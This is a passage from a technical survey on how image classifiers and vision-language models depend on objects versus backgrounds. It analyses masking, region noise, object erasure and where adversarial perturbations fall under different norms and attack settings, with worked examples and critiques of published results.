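Masking lowers accuracy by about 2 points on ordinary pictures and raises it by almost 3 on the new backgrounds. In one example, the ordinary network labelled a jay on a beach "sea lion", and the masked version got it right. The improvement is modest, and accuracy on the new backgrounds is still far lower than on the originals. The test had no same-class control, so part of that drop may come from the pasting. On ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 difficult natural photographs, the masked version got about eight more pictures right, an advantage of 0.11 points.

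Formby and colleagues describe the kept regions as sufficient for the prediction. They are sufficient in that the classifier received nothing else, but the masks kept about half of the picture on average, much more than the objects in ImageNet-S cover. The first network also processes the whole picture before it draws the mask, so it could learn to encode background information in the mask's shape, much as a silhouette reveals an object.

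### Noise on vision-language models

Region noise can also be used on models that answer questions about pictures. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to place its saliency inside annotated boxes, then added noise inside or outside the boxes to check whether the model had become more reliant on the boxed regions.

The middle two columns of the published results are probably in the wrong order. As printed, both models answer more questions correctly when the noise is stronger, which is hard to believe, and swapping the columns fixes this. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with clean pictures, on which the original model scored 70.8% and the retrained one 74.4%.

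| Noise as printed | Probable meaning | Loss, original model | Loss, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside box, σ = 25 | Inside box, σ = 25 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Inside box, σ = 50 | Outside box, σ = 25 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Outside box, σ = 25 | Inside box, σ = 50 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Outside box, σ = 50 | Outside box, σ = 50 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

With the corrected order, the retrained model is more sensitive to noise inside the box, as Gong and colleagues say. Its RFS is 0.11 at both noise levels, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for the original model. With the printed order, the RFS is about −0.1 for both models, which would mean both rely more on what is outside the box. Gong and colleagues also say that the retrained model loses less accuracy when the noise is outside the box, but with either order it loses as much as the original model or more.

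### Removing the background or the object

Removing the background can help one model and harm another. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA recognised 62% of objects in the full scene and 71% with the background masked, while InternVL's rate fell from 91% to 76%. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that removing the background helped models when the object was clear, probably because it removed distracting objects. When a silhouette hid the object's details, keeping the background helped.

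These effects can cancel in an average. If removing the background makes 15 wrong answers out of 100 right and 15 right answers wrong, accuracy doesn't change, although 30 answers depended on the background. Counting the answers that change in each direction avoids this problem.

The opposite test removes the object and asks the model whether it is there. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object in a generated picture with a different one, so the correct answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time. The smallest Qwen3-VL model did best, at 27%, while one eight times its size answered "yes" 35% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret on their own because some models tend to say "yes" to any question.

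In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) correct for this tendency. They took 100 photographs from COCO, used its masks to erase every instance of an object, and filled the holes by inpainting. They left in the objects that usually appear with the erased one. They then asked each model about the erased object and, as a control, about an unrelated object that was also absent. Suppose they erase the monitor from a picture of a desk. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 for a monitor and 0.08 for a fork, its reliance on context is 0.35 − 0.08 = 0.27.

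The average over 30 models was 0.274, but some of that came from imperfect erasing. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 pictures, perhaps because a shadow or other trace remained. Without those pictures the average was 0.228, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Mohammad and Younis also tested whether inpainting alone affects the answers by filling in object-sized patches of background. On the two small models they tried, this had about a tenth of the effect of erasing the object.

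Most region tests use only edited pictures, but Mohammad and Younis also checked theirs on unedited ones. Among 18 models, those that relied more on context tended to report absent objects more often in unedited COCO photographs. The Spearman correlation was 0.78, or 0.89 without the 20 pictures in which objects had been badly erased. They also tried to predict each model's error rate. They multiplied its reliance on context by the estimated proportion of questions on which the scene was misleading, then added its error on ordinary questions. For one set of mostly misleading COCO questions, this predicted an average error of 37%, but the actual error was only 7.8%. On similar questions about OpenImages photographs, the prediction was 32% and the actual error was 29%.

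## Where do adversarial perturbations fall?

Researchers choose where to put random noise, but an attack computes its perturbation from the network's own gradient. Even so, where the perturbation falls often depends more on how the attacker limits the size of the change than on what the network relies on. In the worked example below, two attacks on the same network and picture put 20% and 43% of their perturbations on the object.

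### Absolute and squared values

As with a saliency map, an evaluator has to remove the signs of a perturbation before calculating the object share, using either absolute values or squares:

$$\text{absolute share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |\delta_i|}{\sum_i |\delta_i|}, \qquad \text{squared share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} \delta_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The sums run over all the colour values, and $M$ is the set of those on the object. The chance level of both shares is the fraction of the image that the object covers, as for saliency maps.

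Two perturbations can rank differently depending on whether the share falling on the object is computed from absolute or squared pixel changes. Suppose the object covers 20 of 100 pixels, and both perturbations change every background pixel by 1. Perturbation A changes every object pixel by 3, while perturbation B changes four object pixels by 10 and leaves the other 16 alone. A has the higher share using absolute changes (43% against 33%), but B has the higher share using squared changes (83% against 69%).

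### How the norm affects the share

For small changes, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible without exceeding the size limit.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, moving one colour value by the full $\varepsilon$ doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The best step, FGSM, therefore moves every value by $\varepsilon$, including those with a tiny gradient.

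Under an ℓ2 limit, a large change to one value leaves less room for changing the others, so the attacker has to favour the values that raise the loss most. The best step is proportional to the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

Both are special cases of a general rule. For the ℓp norm, $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$ with $p$ greater than 1, the best step has

$$|\delta_i| \propto |g_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

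The exponent is 1 for $p = 2$ and approaches 0 as $p$ grows. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole perturbation ends up on the values with the largest gradient.

Suppose the object fills 20% of the image and the gradient is three times as strong there as in the background.

| Limit | Change on object : background | Absolute share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 : 1 | 20% | 20% |
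| ℓ3 | 1.7 : 1 | 30% | 43% |
| ℓ2 | 3 : 1 | 43% | 69% |
| ℓ1.5 | 9 : 1 | 69% | 95% |
| ℓ1 | object only | 100% | 100% |

The network is the same in every row. The object share of a one-step sign attack provides no information about the network, because it would still be 20% if the gradient were three times as strong in the background or if someone replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

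The share of an ℓ2 perturbation that falls on the object depends on the network, but it adds little information beyond the gradient. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that most modern networks are piecewise linear. If the original and perturbed images lie on the same linear piece, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label is a rescaled gradient. Measuring where it falls is then much like scoring a plain gradient map, and has the same weaknesses.

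However, the attack follows the gradient of the loss or of the gap between two scores, while a saliency map usually explains one class score. This is why the gradient map for the imagined ship network in the first section lay entirely on the ship, while most of the ℓ2 attack fell on the water (71% by absolute value and 86% by squared value).

### What iteration and clipping change

In PGD and other iterated attacks, a pixel reaches the perturbation limit if its gradient keeps the same sign from step to step, but the steps partly cancel if the sign keeps flipping.

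The result can depend heavily on the step size. Menn and colleagues used 50 steps of 0.0008 with a limit of 0.02, so a value reaches the limit only if it takes 25 more steps in one direction than in the other. Suppose the signs never change on the object and are random at every step in the background. Then background values end up an average of 22% of the limit from where they started, and an object that fills 20% of the image has a share of 53%. With steps a quarter as large as the limit, background values end up 56% of the limit away on average, and the object's share is only 31%. The share now partly reflects how stable the signs of the network's gradient are, but it is only comparable between attacks with the same settings.

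Real gradients are unlikely to divide so neatly. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) describes PGD perturbations as similar in shape to those from FGSM, with many values at or near the limit and noise spread over the whole image. The fraction of the perturbation that falls on the object should then be close to the fraction of the image that the object covers.

An ℓ∞ attack can use the gradient itself instead of its sign. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) made this change to PGD, scaling the gradient to lie between −1 and 1. On one network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, this lowered accuracy under attack from 18.0% to 10.6% at a limit of 16/255. In the example with the 3:1 gradient, this attack starts with an object share of 43%.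 After the object pixels reach the limit, the background perturbation keeps growing until it reaches the limit too, so the share falls to 20% if the attack runs long enough. Studies should therefore report the update rule and the number of steps as well as the norm.

Clipping the image to the valid range can also change the object's share of the perturbation. A pure white pixel can't become any brighter, so if a sign attack would brighten half of the values in a white background, clipping cancels those changes. If the object fills 20% of the image, its share rises from 20% to 33%, whatever the network. For a white object of the same size on a grey background, the share falls to 11%. Menn and colleagues didn't clip their images, because clipping makes a perturbation look more like the original image. Evaluators who do clip can calculate the chance level by clipping random signs in the same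 way.

Saving the image can have a similar effect. If an ℓ2 attack changes object pixels by 0.6 of a brightness level and background pixels by 0.2, rounding to whole levels leaves only the changes on the object.

### Early comparisons with the object's position

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) compared two attacks on three ImageNet networks in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. One used L-BFGS, a general optimisation algorithm, to search for a small perturbation that changes the label, and the other was FGSM. They observed that the L-BFGS perturbations were concentrated at the object's position, while the FGSM perturbations were spread over the whole image.

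This is expected from the table above, because their version of the L-BFGS attack minimised the ℓ1 norm. Minimising the ℓ2 norm with L-BFGS would probably produce a less concentrated perturbation.

Luo and colleagues based this observation on examples and did not report how much of each perturbation fell on the object. After viewing a few hundred pictures, they estimated that L-BFGS perturbations become visible at an average change of about 15 per pixel or a maximum change of about 100. For FGSM, both figures were about 15. The largest change in an L-BFGS perturbation is therefore roughly seven times the average, so these perturbations are uneven, but the estimates don't show where the large changes are.

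Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), however, concluded in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* that most attacks perturb pixels regardless of where the object is, especially attacks that minimise an ℓp norm with a large $p$. They compared maps of the average position of the perturbations from six attacks, including L-BFGS, with the average position of the objects. They describe L-BFGS as minimising the ℓ2 norm, which may explain part of the disagreement with Luo and colleagues.

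Average maps are also weak evidence about individual pictures. Suppose the object is on the left in one picture and on the right in another, and each perturbation falls on the opposite side. The average object map and the average perturbation map are then identical, even though the object share is zero in both pictures. Calculating the share for each picture before averaging avoids this problem.

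Prakash and colleagues used their observation to design a defence that replaces random pixels with nearby ones. It does this mostly where an object is unlikely to be, to disrupt the perturbation without damaging the object. They decided against removing the background completely because classifiers are often less confident in recognizing an airplane when the sky is missing.

### Perceptual penalties

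The size of a change in pixel values doesn't reliably indicate how visible the change is, so some attacks use other measures, such as LPIPS, which compares how two images activate the internal layers of a pretrained network. Azizmalayeri and Rohban suspected that penalising LPIPS would push perturbations into the background, because internal layers respond mainly to objects and changing the object would therefore increase LPIPS more.

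They tested this with a foreground-to-background ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i |\delta_i| \,/\, \sum_i p_i}{\sum_i (1 - p_i) |\delta_i| \,/\, \sum_i (1 - p_i)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that pixel $i$ belongs to the object. The ratio compares the average change on the object with the average change in the background, so the chance level is 1 whatever the object's size.

| Dataset | LPIPS penalty | ℓ2 penalty |
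|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.42 | 1.69 |
| ImageNet-100 | 1.06 | 1.16 |

The LPIPS perturbations lay more in the background than the ℓ2 ones, but were still slightly stronger on the object. If an object fills 20% of the picture, the four ratios mean that 21% to 30% of the perturbation falls on it.

The true ratios may be higher, because the masks came from neural networks and were uncertain. Suppose the perturbation is three times as strong on the object, the object fills half the picture, and the network gives every object pixel a probability of 0.7 and every background pixel 0.3. The measured ratio is (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1)/(0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.5 instead of 3. The lower ratios on ImageNet-100 could therefore come from less certain masks as well as from the attack. The comparison between the two penalties is more reliable, since both used the same masks.

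Elliott and colleagues also penalised changes in internal layers, but found that this moved perturbations onto the object. They minimised

$$(m(x') - T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_l \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2,$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image and $m$ is the margin by which the original class leads the others. $T$ is a target below zero, so reaching it changes the label, and $C^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$. The middle term is the perceptual penalty. Elliott and colleagues argue that ordinary perturbations can be tiny because some changes grow rapidly from layer to layer. The penalty makes such changes costly, so the attack has to alter the picture in more meaningful ways. As they added more layers to the penalty, the perturbation became more compact and settled on the object.

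They then turned the perturbations into saliency maps by squaring them, averaging over the colour channels and blurring the result. The localisation error below is the fraction of ImageNet pictures in which a box around the map's main highlighted region had an IoU of less than 0.5 with the annotated box. The pointing game used the VOC 2007 pictures.

| Map | Localisation error | Pointing game | Pointing game, difficult subset |
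|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation without perceptual penalty | 0.46 | 81.2% | 62.9% |
| Perturbation with perceptual penalty | 0.43 | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Centre of the picture | not tested | 69.6% | 42.4% |

Multiplying the perceptual perturbation by the gradient lowered the localisation error to 0.41, the best of the methods tested. The perceptual penalty clearly helps, but an ordinary perturbation, once squared and blurred, already locates the object fairly well. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because Elliott and colleagues chose the layers using some of the same pictures. The maps also passed a visual version of the randomisation check. As the researchers scrambled more layers, the saliency spread from the object to other objects and textured areas, and then mostly disappeared.

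It is unclear why similar penalties had opposite effects in these two papers. Elliott and colleagues penalised changes inside the network under attack and squared the perturbation, which emphasises its strongest parts. Azizmalayeri and Rohban used absolute values, and their attack, designed for adversarial training, took only a few steps. Comparing both penalties on one network, with the same masks and the same way of calculating the share of the perturbation that falls on the object, would help settle the question.

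In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) limited an attack by SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. They then checked whether the visibly damaged pixels fell in the regions that Grad-CAM++ rated most important. For their attack, 36% did, compared with 13% to 20% for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

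The study did not use object masks, so these figures measure agreement with another saliency method. Its results imply a chance level of about 16%, because FGSM damaged 98% of all pixels and 16% of those were in the important regions. The SSIM attack was therefore at about twice the chance level, and PGD was slightly below it.

PGD may score low because SSIM counts the same noise as more damage in a smooth area than in a textured one. With the usual SSIM constants, noise with a standard deviation of 4 brightness levels lowers local SSIM by about 0.19 where the picture's standard deviation is 2, and by about 0.02 where it is 20. At the 0.11 threshold used for these percentages, only the smooth area counts as damaged. A perturbation of equal strength everywhere could therefore appear to lie mainly on a smooth sky.

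### Averaging over 270 networks

The perturbation for a single network usually looks like noise. Menn and colleagues suspected that it contains part of the object's shape, hidden by noise that differs between networks. They attacked each picture with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the picture for each network. When they averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each picture, outlines of sharks and frogs appeared.

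Averaging across networks can make even sign perturbations informative. Suppose the object covers 20% of the image and each network's perturbation moves every colour value by $\varepsilon$, so each perturbation has an object share of 20%. On the object, 60% of the networks move a given value in one direction and 40% move it in the other, so the average change is 0.6$\varepsilon$ − 0.4$\varepsilon$ = 0.2$\varepsilon$. In the background the directions are random, and the average change over 270 networks typically has a magnitude of 0.05$\varepsilon$. The averaged perturbation has an object share of about 51%.

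Menn and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the shapes in the averaged perturbations. They used 200 pictures from 20 classes, including "ambulance", "teapot" and "great white shark", and divided the perturbations into four sets of 50. Twelve people labelled each set, choosing one of the 20 classes for every perturbation. After the researchers removed the highest and lowest scores in each set, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

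People saw only averaged perturbations from one attack, an iterated version of FGSM. Menn and colleagues used VGG-16, a network they had not attacked, to compare averaged perturbations with those from a single network. It correctly classified 56% of the averaged perturbations from this attack and 5.5% of those from a single network. For two other attacks, averaging raised its accuracy from about 5% to 38%.

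The shapes are recognisable because an attack that only has to make the label wrong tends to weaken the evidence for the correct one. The perturbation resembles a photographic negative of the object and lowers its contrast. Menn and colleagues reversed the signs before showing the perturbations to people. Sometimes the shape is only part of the object. For a dog in CIFAR-10, it was mainly the face. An attack that aims for a particular wrong label can also add new features. When the attack aimed to change the label from hen to cock, the averaged perturbation made the comb larger and redder.

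The averages from different attacks also resembled each other. Menn and colleagues compared the parts of the perturbations that fell on the object using cosine similarity, which is 1 for perturbations that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.13 to 0.31 for perturbations from a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 after averaging.

Averaging perturbations over many networks shows what the networks have in common, so it is a poor way to test one of them. If only one of the 270 networks relied on a copyright tag in the corner, its perturbation there would be divided by 270 in the average and would almost certainly be invisible. An evaluator could instead test a single network by averaging over noisy copies of the picture, but this removes only noise that varies between copies.

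### Steering the perturbation, and recent measurements

An attacker can also choose where the perturbation goes. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty to PGD for changes outside the regions that its saliency method marked as important. On a ResNet-50, this reduced the norm of the perturbation by 56.5% on average, while the network remained 99.99% confident in the wrong label. Much of the original perturbation was therefore unnecessary, and its position was a poor guide to where changes were needed. Some of the reduction may come from adding any penalty at all, since ordinary PGD does not minimise the perturbation within its allowed limit. Penalising changes in randomly chosen regions would show how much of the reduction this explains.

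No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to use object masks to measure how much of a finished adversarial perturbation falls on the object. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) comes close. It uses masks to divide a generated picture into the subject, the part meant to carry the attack, and the rest, and calculates the ℓ2 norm of the classifier's gradient in each region. But it measures the gradient during the attack, not the final change to the picture. Regional norms also differ from absolute and squared shares. For example, if the gradient is three times as strong on an object that fills 20% of the picture as on the background, the object accounts for 60% of the sum of the two regional norms, but its absolute share is 43% and its squared share is 69%.

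Shirian and Vadaei (2026) report the most relevant recent figures in *Don't Waste the Noise*, though they ranked pixels by gradient strength instead of using masks. They attacked ten networks designed to resist attacks, and limited both the average change (4/255) and the change to any single value (about 12/255). Three established attacks, adapted to these limits, put only 10.6% to 11.3% of the perturbation on the 10% of pixels with the strongest gradient, compared with 10% for an even spread.

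The limits allowed a much more concentrated perturbation. Under the linear approximation, the best strategy is to change the third of the values with the strongest gradients by the full 12/255 and leave the rest alone, which would put 30% of the perturbation on the top 10%. Where the perturbation falls therefore depends on the attack's algorithm as well as on the norm.

Shirian and Vadaei then rewarded changes to pixels with above-average gradients. This put 19% to 30% of the perturbation on the 10% of pixels with the strongest gradients, and the attack succeeded 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points more often than the best of the three established attacks. In a separate test on ImageNet, their attack succeeded 24.0% of the time without the reward, 29.2% with a reward for changing random pixels, and 36.8% with a reward for changing pixels with strong gradients. About 40% of the improvement thus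 came from concentrating the perturbation on some pixels, even random ones, and the rest came from choosing pixels with strong gradients.

Pixels with strong gradients may be on the object or in the background, so these results don't show what share of the perturbation falls on the object. Gao and colleagues' masks already cover many ImageNet validation pictures, so measuring that share on those pictures would require no new annotation.

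## Which part of a perturbation does the damage?

The share of a perturbation that falls on the object doesn't show how much of the damage comes from that part. A small change to a ship's hull may shift the class scores far more than a large change to the sky. To measure each region's effect, researchers run the network on pictures in which only the object or only the background has changed.

### Cutting a perturbation or confining it

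Researchers can test the object and background parts of a perturbation separately in two ways. They can compute a perturbation for the whole picture, split it along the object mask, and add only one of the two parts. Or they can compute a new perturbation restricted to one region, so the attack can compensate for the pixels it can't change.

The two designs can give different answers for the imagined ship network from the first section. The ship score starts at 10 and falls by 2 for each unit of ship faded out. The airliner score starts at 6 and rises by 5 for each unit of texture added to the water. The ℓ2 attack on the whole picture added 0.70 units of texture and faded out 0.28 units of ship.

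| Change | Ship score | Airliner score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole perturbation | 9.44 | 9.50 | airliner |
| Water part only | 10 | 9.50 | ship |
| Ship part only | 9.44 | 6 | ship |
| New perturbation confined to the water | 10 | 10.05 | airliner |
| Ship faded out completely | 8 | 6 | ship |

Cutting the perturbation into its ship and water parts suggests that neither part is enough on its own. Confining the attack to one region shows that changing only the water is enough, with a perturbation slightly larger than the original (an ℓ2 norm of 0.81 instead of 0.75), but no amount of fading the ship is enough. Cutting tests which part of one particular perturbation causes the error, while confining tests whether an attacker could succeed by changing one region alone.

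When a perturbation is barely strong enough to change the label, the gap between the two class scores is more informative than the label for comparing the perturbation's parts. The whole perturbation narrows this gap by 4.06 points. The part on the water contributes 3.50 points and the part on the ship contributes 0.56. For small changes, the effects of the parts add up, so the damage can be divided between them.

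With a one-step sign attack the two designs are identical, because the change to each colour value doesn't depend on the others.

### Cutting along the object's outline

Menn and colleagues cut the perturbations for 200 pictures along the ImageNet-S outlines. They tested the parts on four networks that they had not used to compute the perturbations. The ranges in the table cover three attacks.

| Perturbation | Average accuracy |
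|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| Random signs on the whole picture | 82.0% |
| Background part only | 60.6% to 69.0% |
| Object part only | 32.2% to 37.0% |
| Whole perturbation | 13.2% to 19.7% |

The object part lowers accuracy by 45 to 50 percentage points and the background part by 13 to 21. Region size can't explain the difference, because the object's area is only 0.83 times the background's. Every colour value in either part changes by 0.02, so the object part also has a smaller ℓ2 norm, about 0.91 times the background part's.

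However, these perturbations were the signs of averages over 270 networks, so they mainly contain what the networks have in common. The small effect of the background part could therefore mean that networks make little use of the background, or that they use it differently. Perturbations computed on a single network are quite specific to it. Those that Menn and colleagues computed on a ResNet-50 with an iterated version of FGSM lowered its accuracy to 0%, but left the other three networks at 58.5% to 67.5%. Menn and colleagues report the split into object and background only for averaged perturbations. Splitting the ResNet-50 perturbations in the same way and testing each part on that ResNet-50 would show which part harms it.

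Menn and colleagues also varied the strength, using averages without the noisy copies of each picture. As the change per colour value rose from 0.02 to 0.1, accuracy with the object part fell from 33–39% to about 11%. With the background part, it started at 65–70% and levelled off at 61–67%. A background pattern that pushed most pictures towards the wrong label should do more harm at five times the strength, so this one probably matters for only a minority of pictures. But a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, which may damage the object's appearance whatever the pattern. They tested random signs only at 0.02. Testing them at 0.1 on the object alone would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the adversarial pattern.

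In an older experiment, Luo and colleagues took perturbations made for individual networks and split them along the object's bounding box. The part inside the box lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with the part outside the box than with the part inside. The pattern was similar for all three networks and for both L-BFGS and sign perturbations, which suggests that Menn and colleagues' result isn't just an effect of averaging. However, the box also contains some background, and the part inside a larger box will do more of the damage.

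Luo and colleagues used this result to argue that a network does not behave like one big linear classifier. Such a classifier would apply the same weights to every picture, so the most damaging part of a perturbation would not move with the object. They suggest that networks respond linearly to small changes around objects they recognise, and may respond non-linearly elsewhere. One reason could be the network's ReLUs, which output zero when inactive, so a small change that leaves them inactive does not change their output.

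The object part of a perturbation also loses most of its effect when it is resized or moved. Luo and colleagues cropped the perturbed pictures to the object's bounding box, which kept the most damaging part of the perturbation but enlarged it. The attack had cut AlexNet's top-five accuracy (how often the correct class is among its five highest-ranked answers) from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping restored it to 78.0%. When they instead computed perturbations for pictures that were already cropped, moving the crop slightly raised accuracy from 1.8% to 76.8%, so removing the background doesn't explain the recovery. The perturbation has to line up closely with the network's input to do damage, whereas the network can recognise the object at many positions and sizes.

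### How area and norm can decide the result

Comparing an attack on the object with an attack on the background is unfair if the regions differ in size, and the choice of norm determines how unfair. Under the linear approximation from the previous section, an attack that may change only the values in a region $R$ can raise the loss by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i \in R} |g_i| \quad \text{under } \ell_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i \in R} g_i^2} \quad \text{under } \ell_2.$$

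Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss. Both limits come from applying the best one-step attack for each norm to the region alone.

In the earlier example, the object covers 20% of the pixels, and the gradient's strength is 3 on the object and 1 in the background. If we set $\varepsilon$ to 1 and count the whole picture as one unit of area, the damage under ℓ∞ is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the object and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the background. Under ℓ2, it is √(0.2 × 9) = 1.34 for the object and √(0.8 × 1) = 0.89 for the background. The same network on the same picture therefore seems more vulnerable in the background under ℓ∞ but on the object under ℓ2.

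| Test | Damage from object | Damage from background |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, cut or confined | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| ℓ2, confined | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| ℓ2, whole perturbation cut in two | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| ℓ∞, equal areas | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ℓ2, confined, equal areas | 1.34 | 0.45 |

Only the two numbers within a row are comparable. The object's lead over the background is larger in the third row than in the second because the ℓ2 attack on the whole picture already makes larger changes to the object. The object part of that attack has a norm of 0.83 and the background part 0.55, whereas the confined attacks can each use the full limit of 1.

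If the object covers a fraction $a$ of the picture, the object does more damage than the background under ℓ∞ only if its gradient is more than $(1-a)/a$ times as strong. Under ℓ2, the threshold is the square root of that. For an object that covers 20%, the thresholds are 4 and 2, so if its gradient is 3 times as strong, the object does more damage under ℓ2 and the background does more under ℓ∞. For a ship that covers 2%, the thresholds are 49 and 7. In Menn and colleagues' pictures, where the object covers about 45%, they are 1.2 and 1.1, so the choice of norm matters little.

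### Controls for area, shape and norm

*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) shows that attacks succeed less often when confined to a smaller area. The study tested three attacks on an Inception v3 network, using 50 pictures. When the perturbation was confined to a central region covering a quarter of the pixels instead of the whole picture, the success rate of PGD fell from 100% to 36%. FGSM fell from 76% to 22%, although it needed only to halve the network's confidence to count as successful. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which penalises the perturbation's ℓ2 norm instead of limiting the change to each colour value, fell only from 82% to 72%.

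The remaining quarter probably contained much of the object in many pictures, but PGD still failed on most of them. The difference between attacks also fits the formulas. If the gradient is equally strong everywhere, confining an attack to a quarter of the pixels leaves 25% of the damage under ℓ∞ and 50% under ℓ2. The Carlini-Wagner attack can also make up for more of the lost damage by making larger changes.

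The most important control is therefore equal area for both regions. In the last two rows of the table, perturbing the object does three times as much damage as perturbing the background under both norms, which matches the ratio of their gradients. Real gradients vary within each region, so the two norms can still give different ratios. With equal areas, the ℓ∞ comparison depends on the average strength of the gradient, while the ℓ2 comparison gives more weight to its peaks. Reporting both shows whether the result depends on a few very sensitive pixels.

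Matching two regions by area does not make them comparable if one is a solid patch and the other is scattered. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces $L_p$ Norms of Adversarial Examples*, confined a sign attack to a central square, a frame around the edge, or randomly chosen pixels, with almost the same number of pixels in each. They computed the perturbations on one network and tested them on another. When each region covered 17% of the pixels, the central square needed the smallest average ℓ2 norm and the frame the largest in all six combinations of networks. For perturbations computed on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-50, the average norms were 5.3 for the square, 7.4 for random pixels and 10.1 for the frame.

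The attack on the whole picture had an ℓ2 norm of 6.4 for this pair, so the attack seemed more efficient when confined to the central square. Under ℓ∞ it seemed less efficient there, because the largest change to a colour value rose from 0.05 to 0.11. Confinement can lower the ℓ2 norm of a sign attack because, on the whole picture, the attack takes equally large steps on pixels that hardly matter. An attack that found the smallest possible ℓ2 perturbation could never benefit from having fewer pixels. The averages for the regions also include only the pictures on which the confined perturbation still worked, about three quarters overall, and leaving out the difficult ones probably lowers the norms.

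To control for shape as well as area, an evaluator can move the object mask to several random places in the background and run the same attack there. If the object is too large to fit elsewhere, the evaluator can use a piece of its mask. The moved masks will be closer to the edge of the image on average, so the evaluator can also check whether position alone changes the result. Adding random-sign noise of the same strength as the attack to each region would separate the attack's effect from that of ordinary noise.

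### A one-step test on birds

*Top-GAP* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) used region-restricted perturbations to check whether a new design made networks rely less on the background. The design averages only the highest-scoring locations for each class, rather than the whole picture, and a penalty during training pushes the scores elsewhere towards zero.

The test used FGSM to change each colour value by one brightness level in either the bird or the background of CUB pictures. The error rate with a perturbed bird minus the error rate with a perturbed background rose from 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for EfficientNet-B0, from 2.2 to 6.5 for ResNet-18 and from 7.8 to 13.2 for ConvNeXt-tiny.

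Because the differences for the standard networks are small, Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that these networks give equal weight to all pixels. But they report no control for area, and birds cover only about 12% of the picture in the CUB images that Alshami and colleagues measured. If the pictures in this test were similar, the background had about seven times as many pixels as the bird. Under ℓ∞, equal damage from both regions would then mean that the average bird pixel was about seven times as sensitive as the average background pixel. The standard networks were probably much more sensitive to the bird than the test suggests.

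The improvement from Top-GAP may be somewhat overstated. Nieradzik and colleagues reported the best result from several values for the number of locations, while the standard networks had no such setting to tune. They also reported only the difference between the error rates, so it is unclear whether attacks on the bird became more effective or attacks on the background became less effective. One-step attacks may also be too weak to test this design. On CIFAR-10, a Top-GAP network kept 51.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but only 31.3% under 50.

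Top-GAP also improved results on a test that doesn't use gradients. Nieradzik and colleagues trained the networks on CUB and tested them on Waterbirds, which has the same birds on new backgrounds. Top-GAP raised accuracy by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

### Changing a single pixel

Region size matters less if the attack may change only one pixel. The damage then depends on the region's most sensitive pixel instead of the sum over all its pixels, and a larger region only offers more pixels to choose from. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, ran such attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 and 420 ImageNet pictures per network. They separated object from background with human-guided GrabCut and with an automatic segmentation network whose masks they checked by hand. The table shows how often changing one pixel led to a wrong label.

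| Network | Whole picture | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN, CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Attacks on the object work almost as often as attacks on the whole picture, and attacks on the background work about a quarter to three fifths as often. The ImageNet results are less precise because few attacks succeeded. For ResNet-50, attacks on the object succeeded on 13 pictures and attacks on the background succeeded on 4.

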